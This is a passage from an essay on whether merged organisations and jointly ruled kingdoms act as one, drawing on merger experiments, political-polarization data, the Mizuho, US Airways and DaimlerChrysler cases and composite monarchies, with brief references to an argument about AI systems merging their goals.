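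It also leaves out changes in pay, which real mergers often bring. *Redesigning Teams and Incentives in a Merger* reports an experiment, run with managers from a large pharmaceutical company, that varied pay incentives and team make-up separately. Changing the incentives affected performance, so a company that merges its staff and its pay scales in the same month will struggle to tell which caused any trouble that follows.

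### Optimism and blame

Before the merger, Weber and Camerer asked the students to predict the merged firm's average time over its ten rounds. The students had the full record of both firms' times but didn't yet know who would be in the merged firm. Those left out of it would receive $10 for a guess within 3 seconds of the actual average, or $4 for one within 20 seconds. The average guess was 69 seconds, but the merged firm averaged 86. Of the 43 guesses, 33 were too optimistic.

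The students also misjudged why they had slowed down. On a nine-point scale of competence at the task, the acquired employees gave their old manager 6.7 and their new one 4.8. The buyer's employees gave their manager 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2. Managers also rated the newcomer below the employee they knew, but that difference could have been chance. Yet managers and the buyer's employees both acknowledged that the newcomer had the harder job. In one session a manager kept calling a picture the one with coffee mugs, while the new employee knew it as "cupboard in back". When the employee asked whether there was a cupboard, the annoyed manager replied, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!"

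If people blame each other this readily over office pictures, interviews with the staff of a failed merger probably overstate how much the two sides were at odds. Weber and Camerer suggest that the blame may also help explain why so many people leave after real mergers. They suspect that managers would dismiss newcomers too soon if the experiment allowed it, because the managers wouldn't foresee how quickly communication improves.

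None of these students had chosen to merge, whereas companies usually do. Feiler and Camerer (2010) added that choice in *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments*. After developing their codes, participants each bid the extra payment they would need to join a merged group, and the two lowest bidders joined. The bids as a whole implied a fairly accurate estimate of what the merger would cost, but those who joined were too optimistic.

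This can happen even if people are not optimistic on average. Suppose that joining costs a person $5 in lost earnings, and that six people estimate the cost at $2, $4, $5, $5, $6 and $8. Their average estimate is right. But the two who ask for the least, and therefore join, have an average estimate of only $3, so both will be disappointed. Feiler and Camerer call this an "organizational winner's curse", because the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the value of what was for sale. Real mergers would disappoint for the same reason, even without greed or a clash of goals, if the companies that merged were mostly those that had underestimated the difficulty.

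### Political differences

Cronqvist and Pély had to infer a company's values from the district around its headquarters. Duchin, Farroukh and colleagues (2024), in *The Economic Effects of Political Polarization*, used information about the employees themselves. They matched American voter registrations to LinkedIn profiles, which list people's jobs, for about 6.1 million employees at 12,753 companies. They added about 1.6 million political campaign donations by 395,000 employees. They then scored each company from 0 to 1 by how strongly its staff leaned towards the Democrats rather than the Republicans. The political divergence between two companies is the gap between their scores, so a company at 0.70 and another at 0.48 have a divergence of 0.22. That was the average across the study's 2,228 mergers, which were all between publicly listed American companies and were announced from 1985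 to 2019.

To test whether political differences discourage mergers, the researchers also compared real mergers with hypothetical ones. They paired each buyer with up to five companies that resembled its real target in industry, size and stock-market valuation, and each target with up to five similarly matched alternative buyers. Real deals made up about 9.2 percent of all the pairs. A rise of one standard deviation in political divergence (a typical amount of variation between pairs) lowered the chance that a pair was real by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, or 6 to 15 percent of the average. The result held when the researchers accounted for the distance between headquarters, the similarity of the companies' products, and other measures of corporate culture such as teamwork.

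The effect was 0.4 points in years when newspapers reported little partisan conflict and 1.3 points when they reported a lot. Deals between the most politically different companies made up about 11 percent of the total before 2010 and 6 or 7 percent afterwards.

Political differences also mattered more when the companies meant to combine their operations. Where the merging companies put most emphasis on integration in their official filings, the same increase in divergence made a deal about 2.2 points less likely. Elsewhere the estimate was 1.1 points, which could have been due to chance. A gap between the ordinary employees of the two companies reduced the likelihood of a deal about twice as much as a gap between the top managers. According to a summary of the research on the blog of the corporate-governance institute ECGI, the daily work of integration may be more sensitive to political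 divides than negotiations between executives are. If executives' dislike of each other were the main obstacle, one would expect the gap between top managers to matter more.

More employees left after a merger when the two companies were further apart politically. A one-standard-deviation increase in political distance added 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points to the share of staff who left within a year of the announcement, which averaged 24 percent. Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to leave if the other company leaned toward the opposing party. In a merged company of 10,000 people, this fairly large increase in distance would mean 120 to 210 more departures in the first year, a noticeable but presumably manageable loss. Such departures also make the remaining staff more alike politically, even though nobody has changed their mind.

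Duchin and colleagues found no systematic link between political divergence and announcement returns, abandoned deals, later spin-offs or the merged companies' later operating performance. At first sight, then, differing values influence which firms merge and who stays afterwards, but not how well the merger works.

A comparison of merged companies can miss the harm done by a clash of values, because companies avoid the mergers in which it would do the most harm. Suppose two companies with similar values could save $20 million a year by merging and would lose $5 million to friction between their staff. Two companies with very different values could save $40 million and would lose $25 million. Both pairs gain $15 million, so both merge, and a researcher who compares their profits finds no difference, even though friction costs the second pair $20 million more each year. A third pair could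 save $20 million but would lose $25 million to friction, so it stays apart and never enters the data.

Duchin and colleagues interpret their results similarly, as a sign that managers consider the cost of political differences before they sign. They cite a 2022 survey by Graham, Grennan, Harvey and Rajgopal in which 46 percent of executives said they would walk away from a target whose culture did not suit their own. They also note that Ahern and colleagues found fewer mergers between companies from culturally distant countries. The winner's curse, by contrast, suggests that some badly matched companies merge because they misjudge the cost. But the stock market's reaction shows no sign that investors regard politically mixed mergers as mistakes.

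The result for spin-offs is also weak because the researchers looked only three years ahead, and just 5 percent of merged companies had a spin-off in that time. Cronqvist and Pély's corporate divorces took a decade on average. Many companies also dispose of a business by selling it to another company, which a count of spin-offs leaves out. Political differences could therefore shorten the life of mergers without affecting this result.

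Employees' party politics may also have little to do with a company's goals. A Democrat and a Republican in the same payroll office probably agree on how to do their work. Duchin and colleagues attribute their findings to dislike and distrust between supporters of the two parties, but acknowledge that they can't entirely rule out other explanations. If they are right, the employees mainly disagree about whom they want to work with. An AI system might have no such preference, even if its goals differed from its partner's more than any Democrat's differ from a Republican's.

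### The firm as a political coalition

Conflicts of interest remain even among people who understand and like each other. In 1962 the organisation theorist James March described the business firm as a political coalition, with the executive as a broker between its members. He and Richard Cyert developed the idea in a book the following year. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, traces much of the later economic research on how firms work internally to March and Cyert.

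Cyert and March held that individuals have goals but groups do not, which is roughly the opposite of List and Pettit's view. In their account, a firm has no consistent set of aims that all its members share, and an executive cannot create one by paying everybody and having them agree on a higher purpose. The executive instead has to gather enough support for each course of action, and they thought most managers spend much more time and energy on this than on dealing with the outside world.

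Members often stay in the coalition in return for promises about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business-school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organisations over finance and accounting. The promise rewards the dean's supporters, but it also changes what the school does. Similarly, a company might win over a target's engineers by promising to keep their laboratory open, and the laboratory would then influence the merged company's products for years. Members of a coalition keep bargaining, and their old promises limit what they can agree on next, whereas in Dai's formula the two sides bargain once, over the weight w, and the successor then pursues the result.

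Conflict also affects what people tell each other. Cyert and March expected the parts of a firm to bias the information they report to influence decisions, and expected the recipients to correct for this. Suppose the ferry managers expect 100,000 passengers next year. They report 125,000 because they know head office cuts every forecast by a fifth, which brings the figure back to 100,000. This mostly works until a new manager reports an honest forecast of 100,000. Head office cuts it to 80,000, and the ferry line loses a sailing. Weber and Camerer's students also failed to grasp what others meant, but they improved with practice because they wanted to understand each other, whereas practice would mostly make the ferry managers better at exaggerating.

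Gibbons contrasts March with his colleague Herbert Simon, who asked how an organisation can do well even though its members' reasoning is limited. Economists who take a similar approach often assume that an organisation's members all share a goal, like the students in Weber and Camerer's study. Gibbons thinks both approaches are necessary but finds March's more useful for understanding real organisations.

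Haggling between two companies can continue after they merge. Gibbons quotes the economist Oliver Williamson, who wrote in 1973 that markets and organisations fail for substantially the same reasons. Gibbons also describes a model by Powell (2015) in which a merger makes one kind of haggling worse. Joining two firms concentrates control in fewer hands, so members have more to gain from lobbying whoever holds it. The merged firm may then deliberately restrict who can present information, or how far its managers can respond to it. In Powell's model, such rules can be the best available defence against lobbying, even though employees would call them bureaucracy.

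### Rival divisions and the budget

Suppose a division of a merged firm has 10 units of money to spend on one of two projects. A joint project would create 16, split equally between the division and the rest of the firm. A private project would create only 11, but the division would keep all of it. The division chooses the private project because 11 is more than the 8 it would get from the joint one. The firm ends up with 5 less than it could have had, even though nobody has misunderstood anything. The managers of every division may even describe their goal in the same words, as getting the most for their own division, but each group means a different division.

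The firm could solve this by promising the division 12 of the 16. If the division believed the promise, it would prefer the joint project, and the rest of the firm would receive 4 instead of nothing. But once the project has produced the 16, the other divisions will ask for their usual half, and head office may be too weak to refuse them.

*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) models this problem. NBER's summary of their work, *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), illustrates it with the fashion house Gucci. If the handbag and perfume divisions both invest in quality, the brand keeps its reputation and the whole company profits. But either division could raise its own profits by making cheaper goods for as long as the brand's reputation lasted. In the model, managers are more likely to do this when the divisions differ greatly in their resources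 or opportunities.

Extending the example shows why. Suppose divisions that choose joint projects pool what they create and split it equally, while a division that chooses a private project keeps its own proceeds and gets nothing from the pool. If both divisions create 16 from joint projects, each receives 16, so both prefer to cooperate. But if one division is weak and creates only 4, the pool holds 20 and the strong division receives 10, so it prefers its private project, which yields 11.

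Head office can't change how the divisions split the pool, but it can move money between them beforehand. Suppose it moves 2 of the strong division's 10 units of money to the weak division. Each unit creates 1.6 in the strong division's joint project, but only 1.1 in its private project or in the weak division.

| Budget and choice of project | Strong division creates | Weak division creates | Strong division receives | Whole firm |
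|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer, joint project | 16 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| No transfer, private project | 11 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Transfer of 2, joint project | 12.8 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Transfer of 2, private project | 8.8 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 15 |

Without the transfer, the strong division chooses its private project and the firm makes 15. With the transfer, it chooses the joint project, because 9.5 is more than 8.8, and the firm makes 19. An outsider reading the accounts would see head office taking money from its best division and giving it to its worst. The firm could make 20 if the strong division cooperated without the transfer, but since it won't, the firm has to waste 1 to avoid losing 5. The two divisions now act as one, though their goals differ as much as before.

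Rajan and colleagues tested their predictions on American companies from 1979 to 1993, using 108,050 records, each covering one line of business in one company for one year. Diversified companies were worth on average 9.6 percent less than comparable single-business companies, although some were worth more. Companies whose divisions differed more in their opportunities tended to be worth less, and these differences also helped explain which way money moved between divisions. In their model, when divisions are similar, money goes from those with poor opportunities to those with good ones, as an investor would want.

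In the model, differences in the divisions' prospects cause harm even when their managers have exactly the same character and values. Two steel companies run by people who can't stand each other might therefore share a budget more easily than a steel company and a film studio run by old friends. This may be another reason buyers in Kaplan and Weisbach's sample disposed of so many more of their unrelated acquisitions than related ones.

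Chevalier (2004), in *What Do We Know About Cross-subsidization?*, raised a serious objection to the evidence for the model. Such studies assume that companies come to own their divisions more or less at random, and that a division has the same opportunities as an independent company in its industry. But a company chooses what to buy, and it may choose businesses that are unusual for their industry. Chevalier therefore examined how companies that made diversifying mergers between 1980 and 1995 had invested before they merged. If a business was already investing more or less than its industry then, a quarrel with its future sister division can't be the reason. The 9.6 percent gap shouldn't all be attributed to infighting either, since a diversified company might be worth less simply because it bought businesses that were already cheap.

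Buyers in Maksimovic and colleagues' study disposed of plants even-handedly, which also fits poorly with the idea that merged companies always fight over resources. But divisions can compete for new money even when head office closes old plants impartially, so both findings may be correct.

Conflicts between divisions don't necessarily make a merger a mistake. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) model both the benefits of joining two businesses and the conflicts that arise inside the joint firm, which can explain why a merger may be worth making and a later divestiture may also succeed. For example, two companies might save a lot of money at first by combining their warehouses and sales teams. Once they have learned to run these cheaply, they may have little left to gain from staying together, while their divisions still compete for the budget every year. It would then make sense for the owners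 to separate the companies, even though the merger was a good decision.

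## Do the original companies survive as camps inside the merged one?

Divisions compete for money in almost any large company, merged or not. If a merged company is still two companies underneath, we would also expect people in the same department to keep taking sides according to where they worked before the merger.

### Sharing out the posts

Japanese banks are the classic example of camps surviving a merger. Dai-Ichi Bank and Nippon Kangyo Bank merged in 1971 to form Dai-Ichi Kangyo Bank. Large Japanese employers traditionally hired people straight from university and kept them until retirement, so both sets of staff stayed for decades. The bank became known for dividing senior posts between the two groups and alternating the top job between them, a practice called *tasukigake*, or criss-cross, appointments.

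Dividing senior posts equally between two merged companies avoids a fight over who won the merger, and both sides may find it fair, but it makes a person's former employer matter at every senior appointment. Suppose a bank reserves five of its ten senior posts for each side, and a manager from side A retires. The best candidate comes from side B, but appointing her would leave A with four posts and B with six, so the bank chooses the best person from A instead. Everyone hoping for promotion then has to know which side each rival came from, and has a reason to defend their own side's quota.

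It can take decades for everyone covered by such a rule to retire. Someone who joined Dai-Ichi at 22 in the spring of 1971 was only 51 in 2000 and might still have risen to the most senior posts. The arrangement did not keep the bank small, either. A company history, *The Dai-Ichi Kangyo Bank Ltd*, describes it as the largest commercial bank in the world, though a bank's size depends on much besides how well its managers work together.

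A larger merger then put people from Dai-Ichi and people from Kangyo in the same camp, one of three. In September 2000, Dai-Ichi Kangyo joined Fuji Bank and the Industrial Bank of Japan under a new parent company, Mizuho Holdings, according to another company history, *Mizuho Financial Group Inc*.

### Mizuho's computers

The presidents of the three banks that merged into Mizuho all became chief executives of the parent company, according to The Japan Times' *Heads begin to roll over Mizuho fiasco* (2002). When one of them fell ill, insiders feared that the infighting for top jobs would get worse, Euromoney's *Katsuyuki Sugita* reports. Below them, the management committees had equal numbers of officers from each bank, and every administrative decision needed the agreement of all three, according to *Mizuho Financial Group Banking System Failure* by Masayuki Nakao, an engineer at the University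 of Tokyo.

The three banks had to decide whose computer system would survive. A bank's engineers know their own system, and much of that knowledge loses its value if the bank adopts another. Decisions had to be unanimous, so each bank could block the other two systems but could not get its own accepted. The banks changed their plan several times and finally kept the existing systems, with relay computers to pass data between them. Nakao criticized how long the banks took to reach this compromise, not the compromise itself. The delay forced them to postpone the integration by a year, and they still had too little time for testing. They also prepared separately, without telling each other or the parent company how far they had got. Their chief executives heard several times in 2001 that the work was late, and told the computer departments to catch up.

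The new system went into service on April 1, 2002, one of the busiest banking days of the year. It failed to process 105,000 automatic payments that day, and by the end of April 5 the backlog had reached 2.5 million. The bank also charged some customers twice. Part of the failure followed the boundaries between the old banks. Fuji's old cash machines rejected the other banks' cards, and the other banks' machines rejected Fuji's, according to *みずほ問題とコーポレート・ガバナンス* ("The Mizuho problem and corporate governance"), a report by the Japanese think tank Genron NPO.

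Japan's banking regulator, the Financial Services Agency, found in its *Administrative Order Against Mizuho Financial Group* (2002) that the banks had not tested the system properly, and that the department developing it had not told others about the inadequate tests. It attributed the poor preparation to managers who had not understood the risks and had put off basic decisions. The agency did not mention rivalry, but Nakao did, relying mostly on articles in the Japanese business press. Mizuho's own plan for preventing another failure also included developing "a sense of group unity" and fully integrating its personnel, which suggests that its problems went beyond software. The evidence that the camps contributed to the 2002 failure is therefore fairly good.

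The evidence is weaker for the next failure. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011, so many people sent money to one charity account that the transfers exceeded a limit in the bank's overnight payment software. According to the *Investigation Report* (2011) of the Special Investigating Committee on System Failures, a group of outside experts under a former Supreme Court judge, the overnight run stopped and staff took nearly eight hours to restore the lost data. They then had to abandon the run so that branches could open, and process the remaining payments by hand, which led to more mistakes. A second charity account overloaded the system the next day. Over about a week, the bank failed to send some 1.2 million payments on time.

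Nobody had reviewed the limit since the system began operating, and the people in charge barely knew it existed. The second charity had warned the bank to expect a great many transfers, but the department that took the message passed it to an outside contractor instead of the bank's own computer managers. This miscommunication was not between the old banks. The committee did find one remnant of the merger in the separate computer systems, dating from before the consolidation, that Mizuho's two banks still ran. One bank served the public and smaller companies, and the other served large corporations. *One Mizuho*, an online history, attributes this division of the business to a wish to keep the three founding banks in balance. The committee wanted the systems combined, partly to save money, but did not blame them for the failure.

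The regulator was more critical of the organisation. Nine years after the first failure, the Financial Services Agency's *Administrative Actions against Mizuho Bank and Mizuho Financial Group* (2011) noted that Mizuho had promised in 2002 to develop a sense of unity and had not done enough to achieve this. Mizuho Financial Group's *Transformation into "Substantive One Bank" Structure* (2012) explains that, about a week before the order, Mizuho had announced it would turn its two banks into one in practice and consider a legal merger. The legal merger followed in 2013.

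By 2021 Mizuho had merged its banks into one and had a new core computer system, MINORI, but it suffered eight more failures between February and September. In the first, cash machines kept customers' cards and passbooks, and in another, every branch had to suspend counter services for a time. The head of the main bank learned of the first failure from internet news, according to *Mizuho's corporate culture to blame for serial system failures, probe finds*, a June 2021 news report. The Financial Services Agency's *Administrative Actions against Mizuho Bank, Ltd. and Mizuho Financial Group, Inc* (2021) attributed the failures mainly to overconfidence. Mizuho's leaders had assumed that the new system was stable, so they moved maintenance staff away and cut the maintenance budget without listening to the computer department. Among the root causes, the agency listed a habit of keeping quiet about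 problems and doing only what one was told, and it said many of the root causes also applied to the failures of 2002 and 2011.

That last finding is not enough to blame the camps for all three failures, since a bank that had never merged could also neglect its engineers and discourage staff from speaking up. When a reporter at the press conference on the order asked why only Mizuho kept having such failures, the minister replied that several factors had combined, and declined to compare banks (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by SUZUKI Shunichi*, 2021). Years of bargaining between three sides may have taught people to avoid awkward subjects, and the habit may have outlived the bargaining, but the regulator did not test this idea in either order. The record supports only a narrower account, in which rivalry delayed an important decision in the years before the 2002 failure, the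 sense of unity was still poor in 2011, and the regulator no longer mentioned it in 2021.

### Two lists of pilots

The camps at US Airways are easier to document, because the pilots took each other to court. The airline merged with America West in May 2005 and kept the name US Airways. Lawyers and judges called the original US Airways pilots the East pilots and those from America West the West pilots.

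The pilots fought over seniority. An American airline pilot's place on the seniority list largely determines which aircraft they fly, when they become a captain, which days they work and whether they keep their job in a downturn. When two airlines combine their lists, moving one pilot up always moves another down, so any combined list leaves some pilots worse off and a fair one is hard to find.

According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Addington v. US Airline Pilots Ass'n* (9th Cir. 2015), there were about 5,100 East pilots and 1,900 West pilots. The East pilots had generally joined their airline earlier, but it was in worse financial shape, and 1,700 of them were on furlough (laid off with a right to return), while no West pilots were. The East pilots wanted to order the seniority list mainly by date of hire, while the West pilots wanted to order it by each pilot's current rank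 and career prospects. Both groups belonged to the Air Line Pilots Association, a union whose rules required them to negotiate and, if that failed, to accept the decision of arbitrators.

The arbitrators, led by George Nicolau, heard 20 witnesses over 18 days and issued their seniority list in May 2007. They put about 500 senior East pilots at the top because those pilots flew large international aircraft that the West pilots had not flown. They put the 1,700 furloughed pilots at the bottom and mixed the remaining East pilots with the West pilots in between.

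| Position | Ordered by date of hire | Ordered roughly as Nicolau did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | East captain on large jets, hired 1980 | East captain on large jets, hired 1980 |
| 2 | East captain, hired 1986 | East captain, hired 1986 |
| 3 | East pilot on furlough, hired 1988 | West captain, hired 1990 |
| 4 | West captain, hired 1990 | West first officer, hired 2000 |
| 5 | West first officer, hired 2000 | East pilot on furlough, hired 1988 |

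If this airline needs only four pilots, the first list gives the furloughed East pilot a job and lays off the West first officer, who had one before the merger. The second list keeps the West first officer employed and the East pilot on furlough. But the East pilot, who has waited since 1988, then ranks below a colleague with twelve years' less seniority.

The East pilots were furious. They had agreed to binding arbitration, but two features of the merger let them avoid the result. First, the new list would take effect only when the pilots ratified a joint contract, and ratification required a majority of each group, so either group could block the list by refusing a contract. Second, all the pilots voted together when choosing a union, and the East pilots, who were nearly three-quarters of the total, could outvote the West pilots. They formed a new union, the US Airline Pilots Association,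 and voted out the old one. The new union ignored Nicolau's list and pressed for one that favoured the East pilots.

The West pilots sued the new union in 2008 for failing to represent them fairly. A jury agreed, and in July 2009 a judge ordered the union to bargain for the arbitrated list, as the law firm FordHarrison reported. A year later the appeals court set the judgment aside, because nobody could be sure the union had harmed anyone until there was a joint contract with a different list. So the West pilots could not win in court until the airline had a joint contract, and the union had little reason to agree to one that included Nicolau's list.

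In April 2012, seven years after the merger, US Airways was still using two pilot contracts and two seniority lists when it began to arrange another merger, with American Airlines. The Ninth Circuit's *Beckington v. American Airlines* (2019) describes what followed. The union added a paragraph to the new merger agreement to keep the old lists separate, and declared that Nicolau's list was dead. The West pilots sued again and lost, in a decision that the trial judge called very close. The appeals court reversed that decision in June 2015, writing that the East pilots had "simply dumped the rules and found a new rulemaker" that they could control.

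By then, American's own pilots outnumbered the East pilots, who had lost the majority that made this possible. In September 2014, following the National Mediation Board's *Findings Upon Investigation-Determination of Certification* (2014), American's union became the representative of all the airline's pilots. On September 6, 2016, a new panel of arbitrators, working under a federal law that requires a fair and equitable list when airlines merge, also declined to adopt Nicolau's list. The panel decided that too much had changed in nine years and used another method to combine East and West. Some former West pilots kept suing, now for damages from the airline, until the appeals court ruled against them in 2019.

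The East pilots broke their agreement and lost in court, but still avoided the list they disliked by delaying it long enough. The camps lasted more than eleven years. This is a more serious problem for Dai's argument than simple dislike between colleagues. The two groups had agreed on a procedure for settling how much weight each should have, and an impartial panel had followed it. But both groups still existed afterwards, and one had the means to reopen the question.

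Despite the dispute, the company acted as one in other matters. US Airways obtained a single operating certificate in 2007 and was strong enough by 2012 to pursue a much larger rival. A company can apparently have one strategy for its routes and finances while failing for years to combine its pilot groups.

### From equals to a division

At the carmaker DaimlerChrysler, the camps began with the leadership. In May 1998, Daimler-Benz, the German maker of Mercedes cars, and Chrysler, then the third-largest American carmaker, announced what they called a merger of equals, a share deal worth about $36 billion. The merged company had two chairmen, Jürgen Schrempp from Daimler and Robert Eaton from Chrysler, and two headquarters, in Stuttgart and near Detroit.

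Each side kept its own brands, engineers and factories. The deal was supposed to save money partly through shared parts and designs, but Mercedes managers were reluctant to share them. They feared that people would pay less for a Mercedes if a much cheaper Chrysler had the same parts. The savings might have been worth the risk for the company as a whole, but the Mercedes division would have borne most of the damage while Chrysler received much of the benefit. Rival divisions fight over budgets for the same kind of reason, and here the rival divisions were the original companies. The two sides also quarrelled over matters such as pay, because American executives earned far more than Germans in similar jobs.

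The equality between Daimler and Chrysler lasted about two years. Eaton retired in March 2000. In October, Schrempp told the Financial Times that he had always wanted Chrysler to be a division, but had gone about it indirectly for psychological reasons, because Chrysler's side would otherwise have refused the deal. In November, after Chrysler had begun to lose money, he replaced its American head with a German executive, Dieter Zetsche. Kirk Kerkorian, who had been Chrysler's largest shareholder, sued the company for misleading him about the merger. He lost in 2005, but the company had already paid $300 million to settle a similar claim by other shareholders.

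The merged company acted more like a single company once it was run from Stuttgart. Chrysler's 300 saloon, which went on sale in 2004 and sold well, used several Mercedes components. But Chrysler made another large loss in 2006, when high fuel prices turned Americans away from its trucks. In 2007 Daimler sold 80.1 percent of Chrysler to Cerberus, a private equity firm, which makes the merger a "divorce" by Cronqvist and Pély's definition.

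DaimlerChrysler's troubles came partly from a clash of national cultures, as people often say, but fuel prices and the cost of American workers' health care would have hurt Chrysler under any owner. The original bargain offers a more distinctive lesson. If Schrempp's account is right, Chrysler's side agreed to one arrangement while Daimler intended another, and Chrysler's side had no way to check. Dai thought AI systems could avoid this by watching their successor being built. The Chrysler case is therefore not strong evidence against him, though it shows how much his argument depends on the check being reliable.

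### Beyond the famous cases

Writers remember Mizuho, US Airways and DaimlerChrysler because they went badly, so the three cases can't show how common or how harmful camps usually are. To measure that, researchers need to study many groups that they chose without knowing how each turned out.

Li and Hambrick (2005), in *Factional Groups*, studied groups made up of representatives from a few organisations, often just two. Examples include merger integration teams and the management of joint ventures, which are businesses that two companies own together. Such a group has a dividing line, or faultline, from the start, and they expected it to do more damage when the two sides also differed in personal characteristics.

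A merged company could form two groups of six managers, each with three from either parent company. In the first group, one company's managers are 58, 60 and 62, and the other's are 33, 35 and 37. In the second, each company's managers are 35, 47 and 60. The average age in both groups is about 47. But in the first group, a disagreement between older and younger managers is also a disagreement between the two companies. In the second, the 60-year-olds may agree with each other even though they came from different companies.

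Li and Hambrick tested their model on 71 joint-venture management groups, using data collected at two times, and the results strongly supported it. Groups with large faultlines had more conflict and their members worked together less, which led to poor performance. This is better evidence than stories about carmakers, because the sample did not consist of notorious failures.

However, the study doesn't establish how much harm camps do in a merged company. All 71 groups had factions, so it compares deep divisions with shallow ones rather than divided groups with undivided ones. Joint-venture managers also still answer to their parent companies and may return to them. After a full merger, neither camp has an outside employer to please, so divisions may do less harm.

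### Equality or absorption?

Treating both sides equally, the obvious remedy for camps, may preserve them. In *The Disintegrating Effects of Equality* (2007), Meyer and Altenborg argued that equal treatment helped drive apart Telia and Telenor, the state-owned telephone companies of Sweden and Norway, when they tried to merge. The two countries had agreed to treat each other as equals, but the merger collapsed in December 1999 in a dispute over the head office of the mobile phone business, which couldn't be in both countries at once.

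Treating merged companies as equals requires people to keep track of which side has received more whenever a post, office or computer system is assigned. This is unnecessary when one company absorbs the other. A manager from the absorbed company may still care where a colleague came from, but neither has a quota to defend, and choosing software doesn't require consulting the president of each original company. Mizuho's committees are an example of equal treatment, while DaimlerChrysler moved from equal treatment to absorption.

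When one company absorbs another, the absorbed side suffers most of the harm. Daimler and Chrysler called their deal a merger of equals, but about two years later Chrysler's managers were running a division under a German executive.

For Dai's claim, this means that a merged company's ability to act as one is weak evidence of compromise, since one side may be making all the decisions. The companies that tried hardest to give both sides a fair share were closer to Dai's formula, and they seem to have found it harder to act as one. But a company has to apply its formula again at every appointment, and the successor Dai describes would have no appointments to share out.

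### When the camps dissolve

When Delta Air Lines and Northwest Airlines merged in 2008, their pilots also disagreed about seniority, but the dispute ended much sooner than the one at US Airways. Northwest's pilots favoured date of hire, as the East pilots had, and Delta's favoured a list based on the jobs pilots already held. As at US Airways, the two groups belonged to the Air Line Pilots Association, failed to agree and went to arbitration. The arbitrators issued a combined list that December, within weeks of the merger, and the airline put it into use. Neither group formed a new union to overturn it, and the pilots were soon working as one group under one contract.

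The order of events probably mattered. Delta's and Northwest's pilots ratified a joint contract in August 2008, before the merger was complete and before anyone knew what the seniority list would look like. By the time the list arrived, pilots who were disappointed with it could no longer block the contract. At US Airways, the list came first, so each group could judge it before voting on the contract that would bring it into force.

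Delta's merger had other advantages. It did not begin with a third of one side's pilots on furlough, and the joint contract raised pay, so most pilots had something to lose by reopening the dispute. The larger group, which had the most votes, had also favoured a method based on current jobs, so it had less reason to revolt. One successful case can't show which of these differences mattered most. But the Delta and Northwest pilots gave up the power to block the result while they were still uncertain whom it would favour, so they did not need to agree about what seniority should mean.

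## What became of kingdoms joined under one ruler?

Kings seldom sold their kingdoms, so two badly matched countries could share a ruler for centuries. Historians call a set of territories under one ruler a composite monarchy, and most European states of the sixteenth century were composite monarchies. J. H. Elliott described them in his 1992 essay *A Europe of Composite Monarchies*.

Elliott took his main distinction from a seventeenth-century Spanish jurist, Juan de Solórzano Pereira. In an accessory union, a territory became legally part of another and came under its laws. England absorbed Wales this way in 1536 and 1543. In a union *aeque principaliter*, meaning roughly "as equals", each territory kept its own laws and privileges, as Aragon and Sicily did under the kings of Spain.

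Mason (2020), in *1603*, suggests "incorporating" as a modern substitute for "accessory". An incorporating union replaces the members' separate central institutions with common ones. In a personal union, the members share a monarch but keep separate laws, parliaments and institutions, so it is normally a union of equals in formal terms.

### One king and several governments

Solórzano held that a king with several kingdoms had to govern each as though he were king of that one alone. The Spanish king could declare war or sign a treaty for all his kingdoms, but he needed the consent of each kingdom's assembly to raise new taxes there. Aragon's laws stopped him from appointing outsiders to its offices, and Catalan law didn't oblige Catalans to fight outside Catalonia. An observer who treated the Spanish monarchy as a single agent would therefore have predicted its declarations of war quite well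 but badly misjudged the size of its army.

The kingdoms paid very unequal shares of the monarchy's costs. In 1616 Castile supplied 73 percent of the tax revenue for imperial costs, Portugal 10 percent and Aragon 1 percent, according to figures in Abe (2017), in *Not All's Fair in Love and War*. The assemblies of the Aragonese lands bargained hard, so the kings increasingly turned to Castile's, which was easier to manage. Elliott explains that Castilians resented the resulting heavier taxes, while the Aragonese, whose assemblies met less and less often, suspected the king of quietly undermining their constitution.

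Elliott thought such monarchies survived because they suited the local nobles, who could have broken them. The nobles put up with a distant king in return for running their own province, and the king kept them loyal with offices and honours. A king could also use one kingdom's resources to hold another by force, as when Castile's money and soldiers helped Philip II keep control of Naples and Aragon. A personal union's survival may therefore show only that the nobles were content or that the other kingdom had the bigger army.

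### Seven unions

The unions in this table are well documented and ended in different ways. They are a selection, so they can't show how common each ending was.

| Union | Dates | What the members shared | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalmar (Denmark, Norway, Sweden) | 1397–1523, with breaks | Monarch, foreign policy | Sweden left after a revolt |
| Castile and Aragon | 1479–1716 | Monarch, foreign policy | The king abolished Aragon's institutions after a war |
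| Poland and Lithuania | 1386–1795 | Monarch, with gaps; a parliament from 1569 | Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the territory |
| Spain and Portugal | 1580–1640 | Monarch, foreign policy | Portugal left after a revolt |
| England and Scotland | 1603–1707 | Monarch, foreign policy | Became an incorporating union, which still exists |
| Sweden and Norway | 1814–1905 | Monarch, foreign policy | Norway left peacefully |
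| Austria and Hungary | 1867–1918 | Monarch, foreign policy, main army, customs area | Broke up after defeat in war |

By Elliott's rough count, only three secessions from composite monarchies succeeded between 1523 and 1707. The northern Netherlands and Portugal left Spain, and Sweden rejected the king it shared with Poland. By that measure, these loose arrangements were impressively durable. But the count leaves out failed revolts, such as Bohemia's in 1620 and Catalonia's in 1640, so it partly reflects how hard it was to leave.

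A union's survival may also have depended on outsiders. Abe argues that marriages between royal families discouraged wars of conquest, because a king who tried to destroy another dynasty might be attacking his own daughter's household. Poland–Lithuania, which elected its kings, was the only composite monarchy of the period that its neighbours divided among themselves. Abe bases the argument on a handful of cases, but if it is right, some unions lasted for reasons that had little to do with how well their members got on.

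The Kalmar union began with a treaty among three kingdoms, but their interests soon diverged. In the 1420s and 1430s the union's king, Eric, fought Holstein and the German trading towns of the Hanseatic League. The war mattered to Denmark, but it interrupted Sweden's exports of iron and copper, and Swedish miners rebelled in 1434. For much of the next ninety years the Swedes chose their own rulers. In 1520 the Danish king Christian II retook Stockholm and executed more than eighty of his opponents, which provoked the revolt that ended the union.

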